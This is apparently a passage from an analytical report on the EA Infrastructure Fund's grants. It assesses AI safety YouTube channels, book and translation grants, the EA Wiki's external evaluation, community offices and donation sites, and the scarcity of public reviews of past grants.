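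Shlegeris favoured the channel that did less well, but he never claimed to know which would succeed, and the two had very unequal resources. One had a large team and more than $4 million. One man wrote, hosted, filmed and edited everything for the other, and his two published grants came to $89,500. He probably received at least one more, since the renewal covered only 12 months and his funding lasted, with gaps, until March 2024.

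### The price of a viewer's minute

One public study has tried to work out whether channels like Rational Animations are worth their cost. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen started from the time people spend watching and adjusted it for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

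The audience score is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, with Miles's average video set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. If 30,000 people start a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average, they watch 100,000 minutes in total. Multiplying by an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and an alignment score of 1 gives 200,000 adjusted minutes, or 100 per dollar if the video cost $2,000.

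Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewing minutes per dollar. They used viewing data from creators where they could and otherwise assumed people watched a third of each video. They also counted unpaid work as a cost. Rational Animations ranked eighth before and after the quality adjustment because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

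Michaël Trazzi, an AI safety video maker whose channels ranked poorly, disputed both the study's data and its scores. He calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar for his short clips, compared with the study's 18. He thought the study had undercounted their viewing time about tenfold and overstated their cost threefold. Abramovitch defended the cost figure because it included the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid. Trazzi also thought it unfair to score Miles's audience at 12 and Rational Animations' at 4. Abramovitch had based Miles's score partly on about 50 informal conversations, mostly with people at two gathering places for the San Francisco scene. Everyone had named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him.

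Other readers objected to minutes as a measure. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so the method favours long videos. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and Rational Animations, with about five, fell to ninth of ten. Another reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a charity hands out, which is useful only if one knows how many cases of malaria the nets prevent. Nobody knows how many minutes of video it takes to change a career.

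*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* ranks only channels that still exist. Jamie Harris pointed out in a comment that this leaves out the cost of channels that collapsed. This is the study's most important gap for the fund, because a funder of beginners pays for both. A Happier World, which the study does not cover, had about 70,000 YouTube views in 2022 and 2023 against known grants of $89,500. That is less than one view per dollar, though it leaves out 2021 and views on other platforms. Harris still expected the study to be a useful comparison for some of the fund's applications.

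The ranking also gives the average return on everything a channel has spent. A manager assessing a new application needs to know what the next grant would add, and a channel's first $30,000 could return far more or far less than the average.

### Books

Books have a clearer finishing line than channels do. The table gives the main grants for writing or translating them.

| Project | Approved | What it paid for | Result |
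|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan Schubert, book on the psychology of effective giving | $144,072 | Two years of writing and research | Published in 2024 |
| Theron Pummer, *The Rules of Rescue* and *Hypersensitive Ethics* | $81,269 | A year free of teaching, and open access for the first book | First book published, free to read online |
| Tony Morley, *Human Progress for Beginners* | $25,000 | Mainly an illustrator | No published edition known |
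| Abigail Olvera, guide to scholarships | $12,000 | Project expenses and marketing | Published |
| Effective Altruism for Christians, introduction for Christian readers | $10,000 | Writing retreats and perhaps a research assistant | Not known |
| Czech introduction to EA | $8,300 | Translation and printing | Not known |

Schubert wrote *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* with the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, argues in *The Rules of Rescue* that people can have reason to practise effective altruism even if they reject the idea that only consequences matter. Michelle Hutchinson recommended Pummer's grant because he had an impressive publishing record and the book might reach new students every year through university reading lists. Oxford University Press published both books. It is unknown whether either has changed what any reader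 does.

Olvera's guide helps students from poor families win scholarships and includes a chapter on high-impact careers. She had nearly finished the first draft when she applied. The managers worried that she might push EA opportunities on readers who wanted help with college. They therefore approved the marketing half of the grant only after reading an edited draft, which was the closest the fund came to checking a media product before paying to promote it.

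Morley's book was a much riskier grant. He planned about 100 illustrated pages for children under 12 on how life has improved since the Industrial Revolution. Some managers doubted that the book would do much good, disliked the long wait before its readers grew up, or feared that critics would accuse the fund of trying to influence children. Daniel replied that schools and news media rarely teach this history, and that past successes such as the end of smallpox can make people more ambitious about doing good. His rough estimate put the grant in the same range as the average activity of 80,000 Hours. He didn't trust the number and used it only to check that the idea wasn't hopeless.

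Daniel also warned of a significant chance that Morley would never finish the book or that few people would notice it. Morley had other backers, including the economist Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures programme, but he was writing alongside a job and had not asked for a salary. The authors who finished already had either a draft or a record of academic publishing. This suggests a simple test for future applicants, although three successes are too few to prove that it works.

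The fund also gave The Life You Can Save, a charity named after Singer's book about giving, $21,800 to print and ship about 4,000 free copies of the book through an Australian online bookshop. Barnes and his colleagues predicted that this would bring in about $350,000 in donations, assuming the charity raised its usual amount per dollar spent. They also thought the charities recommended by The Life You Can Save were a third to a quarter as cost-effective as those recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator with a stricter standard.

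Each copy therefore cost about $5.45 and had to bring in $88 to meet the forecast. To match a direct gift to GiveWell's charities, it needed to bring in only about $16 to $22 that people would not otherwise have given. That's a modest target, but the forecast took its ratio from the charity's whole operation, and people may well ignore a free book. Barnes and Zhang report that some managers later decided they had been too optimistic about how much of the money would be new, though they still thought the grant worthwhile. The managers had reread the old evidence and had no count of donations from the books.

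### Translations

The Czech Association for Effective Altruism planned a 130-page book and a 20-page brochure of translated articles. In arguing for them, Shlegeris said he knew of evidence that members of the movement who are not native English speakers tend to have unusually good English compared with their peers. He reasoned that unless people with better English are also better suited to the work, the movement must be missing equally able people who would rather read in their own language. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had argued against translating EA material, but Shlegeris thought Todd's arguments applied much more to Chinese than to many other languages.

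Readers who cannot follow English may find little to do after reading a translation, because much of the movement's research and many of its conferences and jobs use English. This weakens the case for using translations to recruit researchers more than the case for using them to encourage donations.

Translation quality is a more immediate worry. Shlegeris thought a poor translator was one of the main risks to the Czech project, and an English-speaking manager can't easily spot bad Czech. He discussed the problem with Jiří Nádvorník, who was in charge of the book, found his plan reasonable and trusted the association to carry it out. The fund later gave $2,500 for a Portuguese version of utilitarianism.net, an online textbook. The fund has published no account of how either translation turned out.

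## How did the wiki, events and support services fare, and who checked?

The EA Wiki is an encyclopedia of effective altruism on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It is the only EAIF project known to have had a paid outside evaluation. Pablo Stafforini, a long-time Wikipedia contributor, led the wiki. He first received $17,000 in 2020 from the Long-Term Future Fund, EAIF's sister fund for work on humanity's long-term prospects. EAIF then gave him $34,200 in early 2021, partly to pay an assistant, and $31,300 later that year.

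### A wiki with two main editors

Max Daniel, who recommended the $34,200, had often heard people complain that EA research was scattered across the internet, with few summaries and no standard sources. In the EA Infrastructure Fund's report on that round, he argued that a good wiki could fix this and give volunteers something useful to do. His main worry was that most such wikis fail, because hardly anyone reads them or their founders drop them within months. He named four earlier attempts in and around the movement that had been of only limited value. Stafforini had written 80,000 words in six months, but Daniel wished he had shown some of them to readers sooner and explained why this wiki would do better than the others. Before renewing the grant, Daniel wanted a clearer strategy, data on readers and a look at what volunteers had written.

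Stafforini's funders had asked him to have the project evaluated, and he approached Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small research group. Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the evaluation together and read it before publication, so it was not fully independent. Sempere, a frequent forum user, said he had started out sceptical.

In *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, Sempere (2021) compared the wiki's costs with its output, then asked whether it had brought the benefits its funders hoped for. Grants up to then totalled $51,200. Stafforini had published about 65,000 words on the wiki, at $0.79 each, or roughly $0.25 counting the 200,000 words in his notes. Experienced freelancers charge about $0.30 a word and senior ghostwriters a dollar or more, so Sempere thought the writing cheap for specialised work. The wiki had 68,627 page views in a year, at about $0.75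 each, compared with about $0.10 for a view of one of Robert Miles's AI safety videos.

The figures on time were less favorable. Stafforini worked on the wiki for between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year, and readers spent about 1,800 hours on it. Sempere thought this was a bad trade because Stafforini probably had more experience than most of his readers. Sempere also gave a lower estimate of 1,016 reading hours, based on an average visit of 77 seconds, but 68,627 visits of that length come to nearly 1,470 hours. On any of these estimates, readers spent roughly as long on the wiki as its main author did.

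Reading time may be a poor measure of a reference work's value, though. Sempere himself pointed out that Google saves people a lot of time even if they spend little time on it. A commenter on the evaluation said that someone might spend 20 seconds on a wiki page that lists forum posts, then ten minutes on a better article than they would otherwise have found.

The wiki did less well at attracting volunteers. The forum had held an editing festival to recruit them, and Sempere counted how many wiki edits each participant had made. Stafforini had made 2,142 and Michael Aird 734. Everyone else together had made about 300, and more than 100 participants had made none. The fund had hoped to engage newcomers, but Aird was a guest manager at EAIF that year, and most of the other active editors were experienced forum users. Aird also commented on a draft of the evaluation.

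Sempere concluded that the wiki had not yet produced enough value to justify its cost. He still thought it worth funding, because a reference work needs several years to build up articles and readers, and the forum was doubling in size each year. But he thought Stafforini could do something more valuable, and would have preferred longer articles or related projects to more short entries. Stafforini was close to burnout, perhaps because he felt people did not appreciate the wiki.

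The renewal followed this advice fairly closely. Daniel and colleagues gave Stafforini five months of funding to spend 80% of his time on the wiki and 20% exploring other projects. They cited Sempere's evaluation, their own impressions and conversations with Stafforini. The evaluation seems to have changed the terms of the grant, though it is unclear whether the managers would have renewed it anyway.

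The EA Forum Wiki is still online after its grants ended, with its pages now called "topics". Each page is also a tag, so it shows both an article and a list of posts on the subject. Anyone with a forum account can edit, and forum staff vet new topics. The wiki has fared better than Daniel feared, and the longer it lasts, the lower the cost per view. If readership stayed at its 2021 level for another five years, the three grants would come to about $0.20 a view, excluding forum staff time. No later readership figures were found.

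### A cheap conference and a costly office

In January 2024 the fund awarded Effective Altruism Sweden $9,218 for a three-day conference for 100 people, or about $92 each. Zhang and colleagues compared this with EA Global, CEA's main conference series, which costs far more per person. Even after they allowed for a lower-quality event that did less for each attendee, the Swedish conference looked much better value than an extra donation to CEA. They also thought EAIF's marginal grants were probably not much more cost-effective than such a donation, so the conference should be better value than most of those grants too.

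If a place at EA Global cost $1,000, a made-up figure, the Swedish conference would be better value as long as each attendee gained more than 9% as much as an EA Global attendee. This comparison depends on CEA being a good benchmark. An extra donation to CEA might pay for something other than conference places, and a cheaper conference is good value only if EA Global is itself worth funding. The $92 also covers only the fund's money, not attendees' travel or any unpaid work by the organisers. The fund has not said how many people came to the Swedish conference or what they thought of it.

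The managers were less sure about an office in Amsterdam, for which Effective Altruism Netherlands received about $23,000. The grant covered roughly 40% of a year's costs, implying a total of about $57,500. The office had received 735 visits from 75 outside visitors and hosted 16 events. The managers valued an hour of work there at €50 and estimated a benefit of around €30,000 (about $32,500 at the time), equivalent to 600 hours of work.

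The benefit is larger than the fund's $23,000 but little more than half of the full cost, so whether this is a good return depends on whose costs one counts. Counting only the fund's share makes sense if the office would have closed without the grant and the other money had no better use. If the other funders would have covered the gap, the grant only saved them money.

The €30,000 estimate left out the connections people made at the office, which may be the office's main benefit. They seemed valuable but had not yet led to any stories the managers considered "slam dunks". The estimate also left out the events, which the managers did not analyse seriously because anyone who mainly wanted a venue could hire one for much less. Users' survey answers were more positive than the managers would have expected for such a project.

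Linch Zhang had a broader doubt about paying for offices. Many of the people who use them already work for organisations that EA Funds or other EA donors support. He thought it might be better to give those organisations more money and let them decide whether desks were worth the price. But no single employer has much reason to pay for the wider benefits of a shared office, where people from different organisations may start something together and newcomers can see how others work.

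His doubt applied to a large share of the fund's spending on services. Between June 2023 and March 2024, the fund also supported offices in Norway ($41,499) and Sweden ($66,000), as well as Newspeak House in London ($31,888). With Amsterdam, these made up about nine-tenths of its grants for services and infrastructure. The grant table lists the London grant as support for Newspeak House "as an EA community hub". This surprised a Londoner who knew the place, because it sometimes hosted EA parties and meetups but did not seem to be trying to be an EA hub. They asked what it was supposed to have done with the money.

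The fund had earlier tried to turn one subsidised service into an ordinary business. In late 2021 it gave Markus Magnuson $100,000 to provide free technical support to EA organisations for six months. Michelle Hutchinson, who handled the grant, wanted these organisations to pay him in the long run. One had told the managers it could afford a contractor but had no time to choose one and would prefer a recommendation from a similar organisation. Another wanted a contractor but could not afford one. Free work would give Magnuson references that might persuade later clients to pay.

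In the same period, the fund gave Leilani Bellamy and Lenny McCline $49,100 for ten weeks to start a company-like service to handle all the logistics of other organisations' events. It also paid a therapist, Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, $19,500 to treat five people on low incomes for six months, or $3,900 per client. The fund has not discussed any of these three projects in its payout reports since then. The result of Magnuson's project, at least, would be easy to check, because it depends on whether clients started paying him.

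### Three grantees that came back

Charity Entrepreneurship received $14,000, $180,000, $153,000 and $300,000 from the fund. The $300,000, approved in late 2021, paid for the 2022 round of its yearly incubation programme. Previous rounds had produced about five charities each, so at that rate the fund paid about $60,000 per new charity. Daniel and colleagues described the programme but didn't explain why they made the grant or how they would judge its success. An incubator's results depend on how its charities perform over several years and what their founders would have done otherwise. The fund has published neither for the 2022 round.

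The organisation is now called Ambitious Impact and has found larger backers. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,303,130 for a farm animal welfare incubator in 2024, about twice as much as the four EAIF grants combined. A funder of young organisations would hope to see this, but another grantmaker's approval is weaker evidence of success than a count of surviving charities and the people or animals they have helped.

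Gi Effektivt runs a website through which Norwegians can make tax-deductible donations to recommended global development charities. The fund gave it $30,000 and then, in late 2021, $270,500, which was considerably more than Gi Effektivt had asked for. The money was for a branding agency, a developer, an adviser to large donors and podcast advertising. Hutchinson was impressed by the team's record and specific ideas. She would have been more excited if the site had done more to interest donors in other causes or in giving their time, although it did promote a pledge to give away at least 10% of income.

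Ge Effektivt, a Swedish donation site that began as a translation of Gi Effektivt, received $105,000 from EAIF in the same period, and a German counterpart, Effektiv Spenden, received $233,000. Hutchinson hoped such sites would eventually support themselves but thought their users were less likely to pay in advance for rapid growth.

Donation sites are easier to assess than most of the fund's grantees because they can count the money they handle. To do as much good as a direct gift to the same charities, Gi Effektivt had to use the $270,500 to raise at least that much in donations that people would not otherwise have made. The fund has not published a figure for these additional donations, even though it based the larger grant on the site's record.

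Charity Navigator, a much bigger organisation, bought Causeway, the platform for employees' giving that had received two grants of $50,000. Causeway had offered staff at American technology companies portfolios of charities within a chosen cause. One of its founders, Ben Horwitz, became a vice president at Charity Navigator, and Barnes and Zhang hoped that this would bring ideas about effective giving into Charity Navigator's evaluations. If it did, the grants could have had more influence through those ratings than through Causeway's users. The managers had not funded Causeway with this in mind, and they have not reported whether the ratings changed.

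### Who reviews past grants?

In a comment on the payout report for the period to March 2024, a reader asked whether the fund would evaluate its earlier grants. A member of the fund's team replied that its next post should probably cover this, since the team was spending much of its time on what had gone well or badly. They had also helped design a survey for Open Philanthropy that asked people what had influenced them, and said the survey shaped their own views on community building. They acknowledged that it was no substitute for publishing evaluations of the fund's own grants.

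In November 2025, Besceli promised a general update and a new payout report "over the next few months". He had first written weeks, but decided that was too optimistic. The latest payout report listed on the fund's page covers grants up to March 2024.

The page lists five grants, worth about $213,000 in total, under the heading "Featured grants with outstanding outcomes". EA Funds gives the amount, date and purpose of each, but no outcome. Besceli had listed the same five simply as examples of previous grants. One is $50,000 for Rethink Wellbeing to run a mental health programme for about 175 people, with expected gains "worth ~30 FTEs/yr", meaning the work of 30 full-time people for a year. That would be about two months of extra work from each participant, at a cost of under $1,700 per full year of work. If the programme came close to this, it was exceptionally good value, but the list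 repeats the forecast without giving a result.

The best-known public complaint about missing reviews is *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024), a post by a forum user who searched the grants database for results. Nicolae found some of EAIF's grants surprising but did not name them. The one grant the post discusses in detail, for a video game, came from the Long-Term Future Fund. Nicolae also mentioned many digital creators who produced barely any content while funded, but did not say which fund had paid them. The post therefore gives a reason to check EAIF's grants but no evidence about any particular one.

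An EA Funds manager wrote in the comments on *Review of Past Grants* that grantees sign an agreement and send progress reports every six months, which managers use when considering further grants. The public does not see these reports. EA Funds sometimes pays in stages, but agreeing on the conditions could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application. In another reply, the fund's side agreed that there should be more public reviews. EA Funds had commissioned some such work but was unhappy with the results. The manager also asked Nicolae for any notes on disappointing grants, to compare them with the internal reports.

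Only a small share of EA Funds' hundreds of grants had been publicly assessed after they were made. One commenter said in 2022 that EA Funds had never published such an assessment, but another recalled a review of about two dozen Long-Term Future Fund grants, and Sempere had published his evaluation of the wiki in 2021.

The fund's usual explanation is a shortage of staff time, and Barnes and Zhang gave the same reason for the gap in payout reports. Reviewing results would take even longer than writing those reports. Sempere planned to spend 10 to 30 hours reviewing the wiki but needed 50 to 80, and other people spent another 15 to 20. EAIF paid $1,700, which covered 30 hours, and his institute covered most of the rest.

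Even so, the cost of reviewing grants looks manageable. Sempere valued the time his review took at about $4,000, or 8% of the wiki's grants up to then. At that price, reviewing all 34 grants that EAIF had made in 2025 by the time of Besceli's post would cost $136,000, just under 6% of their value. At the $1,700 that the fund paid, it would cost about $58,000, or 2.4%. One commenter on Nicolae's post suggested that 2% to 8% of a fund's budget would be reasonable for evaluation, but doubted that funders would like the idea.

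Privacy is another reason. Since 2021 applicants have been able to ask for a less detailed or anonymous report, and the managers can refer people who want no public report to private donors. The managers also show grantees what they plan to publish. These measures protect people who might otherwise not apply, such as someone leaving a job. They also led to complaints that donors could not see how the fund chose anonymous grants, so Linch Zhang included one among the highlights of the March 2024 report. Stafforini agreed to let Sempere publish, which suggests that the fund could ask other grantees for permission.

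Of the obstacles to evaluating these grants, diffuse benefits are the hardest to remove. Zhang's example was a $6,050 grant to free the philosopher Richard Chappell from teaching one course so that he could write for the public. Anyone can check whether Chappell wrote the essays, even though nobody can trace how a few good essays affect a movement's thinking. A commenter on Nicolae's post made the same distinction for digital media, arguing that a video's success is hard to predict but there should be little risk that it never gets made. Another proposed that outsiders mark which projects show signs of having happened, and skip the small grants to save time.

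When EAIF paid Sempere for an evaluation, Daniel and colleagues at the fund offered to finance similar evaluations of its other projects and asked interested outsiders to get in touch. There is no known second evaluation.
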